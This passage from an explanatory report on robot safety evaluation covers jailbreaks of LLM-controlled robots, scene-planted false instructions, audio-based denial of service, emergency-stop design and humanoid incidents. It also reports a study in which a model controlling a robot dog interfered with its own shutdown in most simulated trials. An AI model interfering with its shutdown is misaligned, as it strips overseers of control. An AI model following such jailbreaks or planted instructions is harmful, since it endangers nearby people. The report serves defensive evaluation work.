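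A weakened attack can still be severe. In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), researchers mounted a printed pattern in a real arm's workspace and ran two tasks 50 times each, with and without it. The arm's success rate fell from 72% to 12% on one task and from 58% to 8% on the other.

Moving from simulation to hardware made some attacks much more effective, left one about as effective and weakened others. A developer therefore can't apply a standard discount to a simulated attack rate. The direction of the error seems to depend on the attack, the model and the task, and a developer can find it only by trying the attack on the robot.

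### Attacks through instructions

Jailbreaking means wording a request so that an AI model ignores its safety training. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) introduced RoboPAIR, a program that searches for such wordings automatically. According to Penn Engineering, it succeeded every time against a Unitree Go2 robot dog, a wheeled Clearpath Jackal and a driving simulator.

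Some of the same researchers then built a defence called RoboGuard, which checks the AI planner's plans before they reach the robot (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025, *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*). A second language model, which never receives the user's messages, reads a map of the surroundings and turns general rules such as "do not harm people" into specific restrictions. Ordinary logic software then compares each plan with those restrictions and replaces any plan that breaks them.

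The researchers wrote 70 harmful requests, made up of ten versions each of seven behaviours, such as blocking an emergency exit or colliding with a person. They tried each one on simulated maps of three places, then tried 35 requests on a real Jackal:

| Test | Harmful plans without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Simulated, RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
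| Simulated, RoboPAIR with full knowledge of RoboGuard | Not applicable | 5.2% |
| Real robot, plain request | 0% | 0% |
| Real robot, RoboPAIR | 100% | 0% |

The unguarded planner was about as vulnerable on the real robot as in simulation, but it is less clear whether the defence works equally well in both. None of the 35 attempts against the defended robot succeeded, which gives a 95% upper bound of 8.2% on the success rate if the attempts were independent. They were variations on only seven themes, so the upper bound is probably higher. If the true rate on the real robot were 2.3%, as in simulation, 35 attempts would produce no successes 44% of the time. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better physical result to easier scenes. They may well be right, but chance could also explain it.

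The physical test also left out the harder attack used in simulation, where RoboPAIR could adapt its wording to RoboGuard's responses. On the real robot, the researchers used only prompts that RoboPAIR had prepared against the unguarded planner. The 0% result is therefore good evidence that RoboGuard blocks an attacker who doesn't know it is there.

RoboGuard has a proof that its final plan always obeys the restrictions, but the second model can write the wrong restrictions. To write the right ones in some tests, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The researchers also acknowledge that a badly corrupted map would make the system fail, so someone who couldn't get a harmful request past RoboGuard might interfere with the robot's cameras instead.

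*Beyond alignment* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2026), a Science Robotics paper by researchers from Penn, Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, concludes that robots need several layers of protection that take account of the situation. Penn Today attributes the jailbreaking evidence to earlier research that the paper cites, so the paper should not count as new confirmation of those experiments.

*AI robots can go rogue* (Barez, 2026), by one of the paper's authors, uses a kettle to explain why context matters. The kettle tilts and the water flows in the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a filter that checks only the words of the request, or only the movement, would miss the difference.

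### Harmful requests in plain words

Many dangerous requests need no jailbreak, because the words sound harmless. Alt's simulated episodes could not show whether a model that accepts such requests in simulation would also accept them on a real arm. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* with five tasks, such as putting a can on a burner when the can holds compressed air. They rebuilt each physical scene in simulation and gave the models the same instructions in both settings.

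Six models controlling the gripper's position refused 18% of 612 physical trials, compared with 19% in simulation. The same models had refused 72% of the requests in text. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text but none on the real robot.

Here the simulation predicted refusals well, probably because refusing depends more on what the model recognises than on friction or motor strength. It was less accurate for three models that controlled the joints directly, which refused 41% of 252 physical trials and 31% of the simulated ones. Part of the difference came from GPT-6 Astra, which refused half of its physical trials with a screwdriver and a toaster because it could not verify that the toaster was unplugged and cool, a reason it had never given in simulation.

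In *LEASH*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared simulated and physical results across a wider range of hazards. They ran each of the 92 simulated tasks in their benchmark, RoboRisk, three times and each of the 13 physical tasks once. The hazards include a phone next to a bowl of water, a hand that appears in the robot's path and a note in the scene with a false instruction. Their safeguard, also called LEASH, gives the planner written safety rules and uses another AI model to review the task, each proposed action and risky steps such as opening the gripper.

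Three models took part in both settings. The table shows how often they caused harm:

| Model | Simulated, no safeguard | Physical, no safeguard | Simulated, with LEASH | Physical, with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 2 of 13 | 0% | 0 of 13 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 5 of 13 | 1.4% | 0 of 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 2 of 13 | 5.8% | 0 of 13 |

"Harm" includes near misses, such as carrying a cup of milk over a power strip, and the researchers used safe props such as silicone knives. Without the safeguard, all three models did worse on the real robot than in simulation, but with only 13 runs each, this could be due to chance or a different mix of tasks. The zero harm rates with LEASH are encouraging, but each has an upper bound of 21%. If Gemini's true rate on the real robot were 5.8%, as in simulation, it would complete 13 runs without harm nearly half the time.

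RoboRisk tests tampering most directly through false instructions, which appear in only two of its 13 physical tasks. All five models tested on the arm ignored both notes, even without the LEASH safeguard. In simulation, the false instructions worked once in 144 runs without the safeguard. These results don't show that the models resist instructions planted in a scene, because the researchers fixed the notes in advance and didn't rewrite any that failed. RoboPAIR, which does revise its wording, succeeded 92.3% of the time against an older model.

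The largest difference between the two settings involved people. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra safely moved a blade or other hazardous object past a person's arm or hand in 16 of 18 runs. On the real arm, it refused to move when a mannequin's hand was in the way, and so did Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol. When Zhu and colleagues had replaced the mannequin's arm with a phone or a power strip during development, the same models started at once. Refusing to move is a safe error, but it means the simulated runs provide little evidence about how these models would handle a knife near a real hand.

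LEASH's reviewer was also less accurate on real images. Its check of the initial request was right 81% of the time in simulation, but 67% or 73% of the time on the real arm, depending on the planner. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the poorer camera images caused the drop.

The physical tests excluded GPT-6 Luna because it had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials. This was sensible, and simulation was a good place to test the model, which caused harm in 61% of simulated runs. But the physical results therefore leave out one of the models most likely to cause harm.

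### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, at least in that version of the robot. One successful attack can be enough if the researchers also know how the robot behaves without it. π0 went from completing its task in 10 of 10 trials to completing it in none when Lu and colleagues blinded its camera, which is convincing evidence that the attack worked. OpenVLA went from 5 of 10 to 3 of 10 when they added a false instruction, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

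A failed attack proves much less, only that this team did not succeed with the time and access it had. Attackers don't draw their methods from a fixed list, so the next team may try something else.

How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on how good the team is at finding weaknesses. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a chance w that the robot has a serious weakness, and the team would find it with probability q if it were there. After the team finds nothing, the chance that the weakness exists is

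w(1 − q) / (1 − wq)

If w is 50% and q is 90%, the chance falls to 9%. If q is only 30%, it falls to 41%, so the failed attack barely changes the chance. Evaluators can roughly estimate q by planting a known weakness in a test robot and seeing whether the team finds it, but this works only for weaknesses somebody has already thought of.

Access makes a large difference to q. In the RoboGuard experiments, the success rate rose from 2.3% for wordings prepared in advance to 5.2% when RoboPAIR could read the defence's internal state. RoboPAIR used only 15 queries to a language model for each attack, and someone with a stolen robot could make far more attempts than that over a weekend.

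Tests of defences also tend to favour the defender. Lu and colleagues retrained their models on examples of all six kinds of camera interference, then tested them in simulation on the same six kinds. OpenVLA's success rate under ultrasound blur rose from 0% to 67% on one set of tasks. This is an improvement against a known attack, but the test didn't let the attacker adapt to the retraining.

A report that no attacks succeeded is almost useless unless it includes what the team tried, how long they spent, what access they had and whether they could adapt their methods.

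### Keeping the stop out of the AI's reach

RoboGuard and LEASH are both software and rely on the robot's own perception of its surroundings. LEASH's reviewer takes about 1.5 to 2 seconds per decision, which is fast enough to check an action before it starts but far too slow to stop a moving arm. Safeguards like these can reduce how often people need the emergency stop, but they can't replace it. Barez argues for a physical emergency brake that works when the AI fails, along with zones around people that the robot's arms cannot enter.

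A stop gives more protection against attacks when it is separate from the AI. Suppose an attack gets past the AI's safeguards 5.2% of the time, and the stop has a 1 in 31,000 chance of being broken when somebody presses it, as in the earlier illustration for the Siemens circuit. If the two failures are independent, both happen in about 1 attack in 600,000. If the stop command passes through software that the AI can change, an attacker who controls the AI may be able to disable the stop as well. Both could then fail in as many as 5.2% of attacks, however reliable the contactors are.

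An AI model could also defeat a software stop without an attacker. In Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, a model controlling a robot dog interfered with its own shutdown in 52 of 100 simulated trials and 3 of 10 physical ones. Ten physical trials are too few to show that the rates differ. A model with permission to edit the robot's programs could also break the stop routine accidentally while trying to fix something else.

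A stop that depends on the AI's judgement can also be triggered when it shouldn't be. Steinberg and Gal (2026) showed in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* that an outsider can halt a robot by inserting short phrases that sound like safety warnings into its audio. The attack relies on the model's caution, so it does not have to defeat the model's safety training. A walking robot halted this way could fall.

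Moving the stop from the AI's computer to the robot's ordinary controller helps only if the controller is secure. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes attacks on a widely used industrial robot through weaknesses in its software, long before language models controlled robots. The researchers showed that an attacker could undermine the accuracy of the robot's sensing, the correctness of its control program and the safety of its operators. They tested one model of robot, and planned to analyse other manufacturers' controllers to further confirm that their approach was general, according to the conclusion quoted in Boing Boing's *Industrial robotics security is really, really terrible* (2017).

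Two years later, members of the same group pointed out in *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* (Pogliani, Quarta and colleagues, 2019) that factories often connect machines that were never designed to be on a network, and can't replace them quickly. The cybersecurity requirements in ISO's 2025 robot standard do not by themselves change the controllers already in factories.

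The safest arrangement for a fixed arm is a stop circuit that the AI's computer can read but not control. The AI needs to detect that somebody has pressed the button so it stops planning movements, but it should have no way to hold the contactors closed, reset the stop or change the safety controller's program. The same restriction should apply to any computer the AI can log into.

An evaluator can check much of this directly by pressing the button while the AI's computer is switched off, and again while it is frozen. In a harder test, a security tester gets full control of that computer and tries to keep the arm moving while the evaluator presses the button. If the arm stops, the evaluator has learned only that this tester's attack failed. But if the wiring diagram and an inspection of the cabinet show that the computer has no connection through which it could keep the motors powered, the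 evaluator no longer has to guess how clever an attacker working through that computer might be.

This separation is harder to achieve in walking robots. In Ding and colleagues' G1, the stop relies on the robot's own computer and balance software. A designer could put the balance software on a separate computer that the AI can command but not reprogram. The AI then could not rewrite the stop, but it could still move the robot into a position where it cannot stop safely.

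## Evidence from robots in use

In the stopping tests described so far, the researchers knew how to stop the robot and had planned when to do it. In everyday use, the person closest to the robot may be a waiter or a child. News reports of five incidents with humanoid robots in 2026 contain no clear case of an emergency stop failing after somebody pressed it, and most leave it unclear whether anybody pressed one.

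### The restaurant robot that kept dancing

In early 2026, a humanoid robot that greets customers at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California, began dancing beside a table. *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant*, a local television report by KTVU, describes it slapping the table and sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee couldn't pull it away, so two more came to help, and the robot kept marching in place while they held it. Ngo (2026), relaying reporting by The Mercury News in *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao hot pot*, writes that all three had to duck repeatedly to avoid its hands. An employee said the only consequence was spilled sauce.

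The robot probably had an emergency stop. The American Bazaar, citing TechCrunch, says it appears to be an AgiBot X2, and AgiBot's *User Manual X2* tells users to learn where the emergency stop button is on the remote control. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* reports that Joanna Stern, NBC News' chief technology analyst, said the robot had to have a kill switch, which the staff couldn't use at the time. "Had to have" suggests that she reasonably inferred the switch existed rather than inspected the robot.

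The accounts are less clear about who could reach the stop. The Daily Beast's *restaurant staff struggle to restrain dancing robot causing dining room chaos* describes employees fumbling with a remote control, while in Ngo's account one of them held the robot from behind and tried to get into its control app. Opening an app and finding the right icon takes several actions, which are hard to do while holding a robot that is swinging its arms. A button on a remote control is better, but only if someone has the remote in their hand or pocket when the trouble starts.

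Accounts differ on how the dance ended. KTVU says that staff eventually deactivated the robot and that it froze mid-dance. Asianet Newsable's *Humanoid Robot Abandons Duties to Dance in California Restaurant, Video Goes Viral* says it finished its routine with a dab, which would mean that nobody stopped it. KTVU's version seems more reliable, because Asianet Newsable also places the restaurant in Southern California, and Cupertino is in the north of the state. But KTVU doesn't say whether the staff used the emergency stop, the app or something else. If the robot froze on its feet, its motors probably still had power, because a two-legged robot normally sags when the power goes off. That would suggest a software stop, but it is hard to be sure because three people were holding the robot.

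Fox Business' *Restaurant robot goes haywire, sends tableware flying* says that the robot kept going for another minute. The Unitree G1 in Ding and colleagues' experiment took at most about a second to stop moving after receiving a stop message. If the restaurant's robot was at all similar, almost all of that minute passed before it received any command to stop. Tests that measure from the button press leave out that time.

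Haidilao told NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". According to eWeek, the company said the movements were preprogrammed, but staff had moved the robot closer to a table than usual at a guest's request. An employee quoted in The Daily Beast said somebody had pressed "crazy dance" in a tight space. The company has an interest in denying a malfunction, but its explanation is consistent with the employee's, and AgiBot's manual warns against using the X2 in cramped or crowded places.

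If they are right, nothing broke, so a PFHD calculation would count no failure. A developer who tested the same dance in an empty simulated room would have seen nothing go wrong.

### The kick in Urumqi

On 1 June 2026, a humanoid robot performing martial arts at a botanical garden in Urumqi, Xinjiang, turned and kicked a boy in the stomach. Sing Tao Headline's *宇树科技︱机械人新疆「卖武」失手 Side Kick踢低男童︱有片* (2026) identifies the robot as a Unitree G1 and puts the boy's age at about six. TVB News' *China robot attack on a boy mid-show, and HK's LegCo discussion* (2026) reports that he had no serious injury and that his parents went to the police.

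Liberty Times' *中國兒童節驚魂！機器人武術表演「飛踢」 男童蜷縮倒地畫面曝光* (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper's summary of Chinese reports, says that the park's manager was operating this robot. There was no cordon, and nobody was keeping the crowd back. The parents complained that staff did not react. None of these reports mentions an emergency stop, so it is unknown whether the manager had one to hand.

Reports also disagree about how this incident ended. Sing Tao Headline reports that the robot stopped performing at once and moved backwards. The Bulgarian report *Робот изрита дете по време на демонстрация в Китай (Видео)*, from 24 Chasa, says that it staggered back slightly, regained its balance and carried on as if nothing had happened. Neither account shows that a person stopped the robot, and both could describe the same second or two of video, since a robot that has just kicked something solid has to step back to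 stay upright.

A faster operator might not have helped. If the kick took one second from start to contact, and the operator needed one second to notice the boy and press a button, the robot would have received the command just as its foot reached him. To prevent the injury, the operator would have had to press the button before the kick began, when the boy only looked too close. A barrier can keep people out of reach without anyone having to watch, and TVB News reports that some commentators called for buffer zones after the accident.

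Reporters found out little more. According to Sing Tao Headline, the park hung up on the newspaper Dahe Daily and then stopped answering, and staff at the government bureau responsible for the park said the person in charge was busy. The park posted videos, including one in which the robot wore a sign blaming its kung-fu master. Liberty Times quotes a caption advertising all-day robot martial arts for visitors who could take a beating.

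### Cordons, falls and stray signals

A cordon gives little protection if it is too close to the robot. On 21 March 2026, a humanoid robot dancing inside a cordoned-off area spun round with its arms stretched out and hit a child in the face. BroBible's *Another Dancing Humanoid Robot Struck A Child* says that the robot continued its routine while its handlers tried to drag it away. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), from the OECD, which runs a public monitor of AI incidents, appears to describe the same event. It places the incident in a shopping mall and says that the robot failed to detect the child.

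The handlers in the mall and the staff in the restaurant both grabbed the robot. This is a natural reaction, but it puts people within reach of the arms and under the robot if it falls. It suggests that training should include practising with the stop until pressing it comes more naturally than grabbing the robot. An inexpensive physical test can check this. A tester starts an unexpected movement at a safe distance from an employee who has not been warned, and measures how long the employee takes to press the button.

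At a school sports day in Xinjiang in May 2026, a robot tripped, fell and kept throwing kung-fu kicks, according to NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral*. Cutting the power is usually the safer choice once a robot is on the ground, because it has much less far to fall than a standing one. NDTV doesn't say whether anybody tried to cut the power. A robot could also be designed to detect a fall and end its routine by itself, and testers can easily check for that on a padded floor.

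The incident most relevant to tampering happened at a university sports event in Xi'an, where a humanoid unexpectedly hugged a student during a dance. OECD's *Robot Malfunction at Chinese University Event Leads to Unintended Physical Contact* (2026) attributes this to interference from drone signals and reports that nobody was hurt. The summary is labelled "AI generated", so the explanation needs confirmation. If it is correct, a much better response would have been to stand still, as Ding and colleagues' robot is meant to do when it stops receiving valid messages. It would matter a great deal to an evaluator whether the Xi'an robot lost messages, received garbled ones or acted on a command meant for something else, because an attacker might be able to cause the same thing deliberately.

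Security researchers also publish weaknesses in robots that are already on sale, as Quarta and colleagues did with an industrial robot controller. A published weakness doesn't show how often anyone has exploited it or how many owners have installed a fix. Someone assessing a particular robot has to check which software version it runs, not just whether the manufacturer has released an update.

### When the people in charge remove the protection

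Moving the restaurant robot closer to a table had much the same effect as removing a guard, though it was not tampering in the usual sense. The robot's normal position had kept its arms away from the diners. When the staff moved it to please a guest, the emergency stop became the main protection instead of the backup. The same happened in Urumqi, where the audience at a show without a cordon could stand close enough to be kicked.

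Factory workers can have an incentive to remove protection. Suppose a light curtain stops a robot unnecessarily ten times in a shift, and each restart takes three minutes. Bypassing the curtain saves half an hour per shift. The worker and any supervisor measured on output notice the saving immediately. The injury that the curtain would have prevented may not happen for years, and it may happen to someone else.

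Bypassing by legitimate users belongs in an assessment of resistance to tampering because these users already have the keys, passwords and time alone with the machine that an outside attacker has to work for. They also know which safeguards get in the way. An impatient technician may still bypass the light curtain on a robot that withstands a skilled attack over the network. If owners have bypassed the curtain on 1 robot in 100, a randomly chosen curtain has at least a 1% chance of not working, however good its components are.

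An evaluator can look for signs that people have defeated a safety device, such as a difference between the devices on the drawing and those on the factory floor, or a light curtain in a busy cell that has not stopped the robot for months. The most useful remedy is often to reduce unnecessary stops, since people have little reason to defeat a device that rarely annoys them.

Commercial pressure can also affect safety before a robot reaches a customer. In a lawsuit filed on 21 November 2025, the former head of product safety at Figure AI, an American maker of humanoid robots, alleges that the company dropped the certification of an emergency stop. Figure denies his claims. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, so the complaint by itself is weak evidence of what happened at the company.

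If the allegation is true, no independent body had completed a check of the stop's design and failure data. The stop may still work well, and pressing the button would not reveal the missing check. Disputes like this one are worth following because court cases sometimes reveal internal plans and test records that outsiders would not otherwise see. A buyer of any humanoid can also ask for the certificate and check which parts of the stop chain it covers.

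### Why incident records do not give a failure rate

It is tempting to collect accidents like these and calculate how often emergency stops fail. The calculation needs two numbers:

failure rate = failed presses / all presses

Accident reports alone cannot show how reliable emergency stops are, because the failure rate also depends on how many times people pressed them. Suppose a database lists three stops that failed in one year. The failure rate would be 1% if people pressed stops 300 times that year, but 1 in a million if they pressed them 3 million times.

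Injury records are particularly bad at supplying the second number, because a stop that works in time usually leaves no injury to record. News reports have a similar bias. Suppose people press stops in 10,000 emergencies and 10 of the stops fail. Journalists hear about half of the failures, which make dramatic videos, but only about 1 in 2,000 of the successes:

| Result | What happened | What reached the news |
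|---|---|---|
| Stop worked | 9,990 | 5 |
| Stop failed | 10 | 5 |

If news stories covered as many failed stops as successful ones, someone who counted the stories would conclude that half of all stops fail, even if the true figure were 1 in 1,000. News stories can also undercount failures, because a stop that fails inside a private factory, with no customer filming, may never become public. Nobody can correct the count without knowing how many failed and successful stops go unreported.

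Records of robot incidents often don't show whether anyone used the emergency stop. *Incident 1536* in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, describes a robot's kick in Urumqi. The entry lists the date, the alleged developer and operator, the people harmed and the type of system. It says that there were no clear barriers and that the cause of the kick was not established, but it doesn't say whether anyone pressed a stop. Most of the five reports it links to describe the same video, so they are not five independent investigations.

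Coverage is also very uneven. Among the incidents that the database lists as similar, one in which a security robot rolled over a child in a shopping mall in 2016 has 27 reports. Another from that year, in which a robot smashed a glass booth and injured a visitor at a Chinese technology fair, has two. Since an injury can get so little coverage, others have probably had none.

The word "malfunction" is also unreliable. The OECD's summary attributes the Shaanxi injury partly to an "AI malfunction", but it also reports that experts want compulsory collision avoidance on public robots. If this robot had no such system, it was performing its routine as programmed when it failed to detect the child. Haidilao says its own robot was also performing as programmed. A database of collisions would leave out harm that involves no contact. TVB News mentions an elderly woman in Macao who went to hospital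 after a robot startled her.

Even if the restaurant staff did press the emergency stop and it worked, a single success is weak evidence that the stop is reliable. By the formula for failure-free trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability would be 95%.

Robots could record the missing numbers. After the Urumqi accident, Wong Kam-fai, a Hong Kong lawmaker, asked whether the government would require developers to keep records of their algorithms' decisions. A much simpler record would be more useful for judging a stop: the time of each press, whether it was a test or an emergency, and how long the robot took to stop moving. The record has to come from something that keeps working when the stop fails, because a button with a loose contact block sends no signal for the controller to log. For routine tests, a technician can record the results on a checklist.

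If the owners of 1,000 robots tested each robot's emergency stop once a month and reported every result, they would record 12,000 presses a year. If every press worked and the trials were independent, the upper bound on the failure probability would be about 1 in 4,000 per press. That is far higher than the failure rates manufacturers calculate, but the presses would cover 1,000 separate installations, with whatever wiring mistakes, oil and vibration each one has.

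The log would still not include emergencies in which nobody pressed the button. Suppose people press it in time in nine emergencies out of ten, and the stop then fails 1 time in 31,000, as in the earlier illustration for the Siemens circuit. The stop would fail to help in about one emergency in ten. Making the hardware ten times more reliable would lower that share by less than 0.003 percentage points, while putting the button where staff can reach it could lower it much more.

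## How evaluators decide when there is no number

Evaluators usually have to decide whether a robot may start work long before its owner has logged thousands of presses of the stop button. They can decide without a measured failure rate, but some methods show what is unknown much more clearly than others, and a single overall score probably shows it least clearly.

### What an overall score can hide

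Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, offers a score from 0 to 100 for judging whether a robot arm's control software is ready for industrial use. It comes from 68 simulated pick-and-place scenarios and has five parts:

| Part | Points | Full marks for |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp success | 30 | Succeeding in at least 92% of scenarios |
| Collisions | 25 | No collisions at all |
| Cycle time | 20 | Keeping to the baseline controller's time |
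| Edge cases | 15 | Succeeding in every edge-case scenario |
| Change from baseline | 10 | Succeeding at least as often as the baseline |

Neither the emergency stop nor tampering affects the score, so a robot with a disconnected stop button would score the same as one with a working button. Ten of the scenarios are labeled "adversarial", but they contain dim light, clutter, slippery surfaces and moving disturbances, and nobody in them is trying to make the robot fail.

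A robot can also earn points without doing anything useful. A fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, a vision-language-action model, failed all 68 scenarios and still scored 49. It earned points for safety because it never hit anything, and for speed because it took only 2.2 seconds per attempt, even though it missed the object. A conventional scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios and scored 76.

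The published formula doesn't seem to produce either of those scores. A model with no successes can earn at most 45 points, 25 for avoiding collisions and 20 for cycle time. A controller that always succeeds without a collision should get at least 80, unless the cycle-time score can be negative. Kim may have used a slightly different formula from the published one. Someone who saw only the final scores could not have noticed the discrepancy.

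Kim argues that the score shows meaningful differences in safety even between models that never succeed. SmolVLA, for example, collided in 66 of the 68 scenarios and scored 1. The differences are real, but the number of collisions shows them more clearly than the score.

The same GR00T model had succeeded in 97.65% of tests in a different simulator. Kim attributes the collapse to differences in graphics, physics and objects. The scripted controller's perfect record shows that the scenarios could be completed. But the controller probably didn't use the camera images, so its success doesn't rule out a fault in how the images reached the AI models. Either way, the near-perfect result in one simulator did not predict the result in the other.

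Adding the emergency stop to the score would not help much, because in any weighted sum, good marks elsewhere can make up for a dangerous failure. If the stop were worth 10 points out of 100, a robot whose stop never worked could still score 90.

### Letting one failure decide

Kim also applies a pass-or-fail test, which is a better guide than the score. To pass, a robot has to meet five requirements, including at least 92% grasp success and no collisions, so GR00T fails.

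An evaluator could treat the emergency stop in the same way. For example, the robot might pass only if it stops within a stated distance every time somebody presses the button at the most dangerous moments of its task. A "pass" can sound more certain than it is, especially after only a dozen trials, so the verdict should always include the number of trials.

Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, puts a veto inside a score. The scale grades AI systems in general, and its section on robots counts incidents per 100 hours of real operation. If n, m, j and c are the rates of near misses, minor, major and critical incidents, the safety score is

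1 − min(1, 0.25n + m + 5j + 20c)

A robot with two near misses and one minor incident in 500 hours has n = 0.4 and m = 0.2, so its safety score is 0.7. By the formula alone, a robot that severely injured one person in 10,000 hours would score 0.8. Chojecki therefore adds a rule that a single critical incident sets the safety score to zero. Chojecki then multiplies the safety score by the robot's real-world success rate and by a measure of how closely that rate matches its success rate in simulation, and takes the cube root. A safety score of zero makes the whole result zero, however good the robot is at its job.

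This is a much better way to treat severe harm, but a clean record can mean that the robot has hardly been used. A robot that has run for ten hours without an incident gets a perfect safety score, even though the 95% upper bound on its incident rate is about 30 per 100 hours. A broken stop button also causes no incident until somebody needs it.

Chojecki's example of a near miss includes a protective stop. Four protective stops in 100 hours reduce the safety score to zero, which gives an owner an incentive to bypass the light curtain. An evaluator who borrows the formula should leave out stops that worked as intended.

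For an emergency stop, missing evidence should count as a failure too. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes something close to this, grading the case for trusting a robot from T0, where nobody has substantiated any claim, to T5, where the claim stays justified as the robot and its surroundings change. The grade depends on capability, safety, system design, evidence and management during use, and can't be higher than the weakest safety-critical area allows. Even T1 requires independent limits on the robot's movement, including an emergency stop, so a robot with a highly capable AI model but no evidence about its stop would stay at T0. The paper leaves the thresholds to future standards, so it doesn't specify how much evidence is enough.

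### Saying that nobody has tested it

The simplest honest verdict is "not tested". Ding and colleagues in effect gave this verdict by not publishing a PFHD for their humanoid's complete stop chain. It takes no extra work, and nobody can mistake it for a measurement.

It does have two drawbacks. A manufacturer that may leave a box blank has little reason to pay for the test, and the label doesn't protect a person standing next to the robot. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, addresses the second problem at trade fairs. It lets a company display a machine that doesn't comply, as long as a visible sign makes this clear and the company doesn't sell the machine until it complies. Demonstrations also require adequate measures to protect people. Pairing the label with a restriction in this way seems right for any robot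 with an untested stop.

### Asking experts for a rating

When evaluators can't measure a property, they often ask experts to rate it, for instance by giving a robot's resistance to tampering a mark out of 5. The result depends heavily on what the marks mean. One engineer may use 3 to mean "average for this industry" and another to mean "I found nothing wrong but didn't check thoroughly".

A scale works better when each mark corresponds to something that other people can check. This is an illustrative scale for evidence about tampering:

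| Rating | What has happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody has looked |
| 1 | The manufacturer has described its defences |
| 2 | An outsider has inspected the design and this robot's settings |
| 3 | Testers have tried published attacks on the robot |
| 4 | Testers with full access have attacked it and adapted their methods |
| 5 | Testers repeat the work for a 4 after every significant update |

Two engineers with the same test report should give nearly the same mark on this scale. The scale rates the evidence, not the robot, so the evaluator has to record the test results separately. Thorough testing can earn a 4 even when the robot turns out to be very easy to attack.

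The marks rank robots but don't measure how far apart they are, so averages can mislead. Averages can also hide disagreement. Marks of 3, 3 and 3 have the same average as marks of 1, 3 and 5, but the expert who gave the 1 may know about a weakness that the others missed. It is safer to report every mark and find out why the lowest was given before deciding anything.

Evaluators can also measure how far raters agree. The usual statistic for two raters is Cohen's kappa,

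κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose two inspectors judge the same 100 robots, and each passes 90 and fails 10. They agree on 84, which sounds good. But chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so κ is only 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Of the ten robots that each inspector failed, only two were the same, so at least one of them must be poor at recognising bad robots.

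Raters with similar training may share a blind spot, so they can agree and still be wrong. Evaluators can partly check raters, as they can security testers, by planting known faults and seeing who finds them. Raters should also write down their ratings separately before discussing them, because otherwise they may all adopt the most senior person's opinion.

Eide and Holt propose a rating scheme in which independent reviewers would score a robot on eight dimensions, including whether it refuses requests outside its authority. Decisions would be based on the separate scores, with any overall score secondary. They also cite research from Norwegian care settings that favoured repeated workshops with recorded dissent over completing a checklist once. Recording dissent seems especially valuable when assessing resistance to tampering, because the one person who disagrees may have thought of an attack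 that nobody else considered.

Critics of expert rating object that a score such as "3 out of 5" hides ignorance because it looks like a measurement. Once the score is in a spreadsheet, somebody will multiply it by a weight and forget where it came from. The usual reply is that whoever approves the robot has to make a judgement anyway, and other people can challenge that judgement only if it is written down. They can then ask why the robot got a 3 instead of a 2.

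The reply is convincing only if the rating comes with its evidence and a statement of what would change it. A 3 without these is almost as hard to challenge as no rating. Where possible, experts should also give a range, such as "between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 presses will fail". If the acceptable limit falls inside that range, everyone can see that the experts don't know whether the stop is good enough.

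### Requiring a feature, or assuming an attacker

An evaluator can sometimes require a design feature instead of a measured result. ISO's emergency-stop standard, for instance, requires the stop to override other functions. An evaluator might also require a contact block that stops the machine if it comes loose, or wiring that gives the AI's computer no way to keep the motors powered. An inspector can check these features on every robot, and nobody has to estimate a probability.

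But a robot can have the right feature and still be dangerous. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out that an emergency button offers little protection if the operator lacks the information, training, access or time to use it. A required feature may also suit only the machines that the rule's writers had in mind. For example, a rule that the stop must cut power immediately suits a fixed arm but not a walking robot.

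Evaluators can grade defences against tampering by the kind of attacker they are meant to withstand. The security levels in IEC 62443, a family of standards for industrial control systems, range from protection against accidental misuse to protection against skilled, determined attackers with plenty of resources. Evaluators using this approach don't have to estimate how often attacks will happen, and a customer can choose a level to suit the site. A robot in a locked workshop with no network connection probably needs less protection than one that strangers can reach over the internet.

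Guessing who will attack is difficult. A technician with a key to the cabinet may have little skill but more access than most criminals. The skill needed for an attack can also fall suddenly. With a program such as RoboPAIR, for example, an attacker doesn't have to word a jailbreak by hand. Evaluators should therefore state the attacker's assumed access as well as their skill, and review both when someone publishes a new tool. People also have to test the level by attacking the robot, since otherwise it describes only what the designers intended.

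### What European law will require

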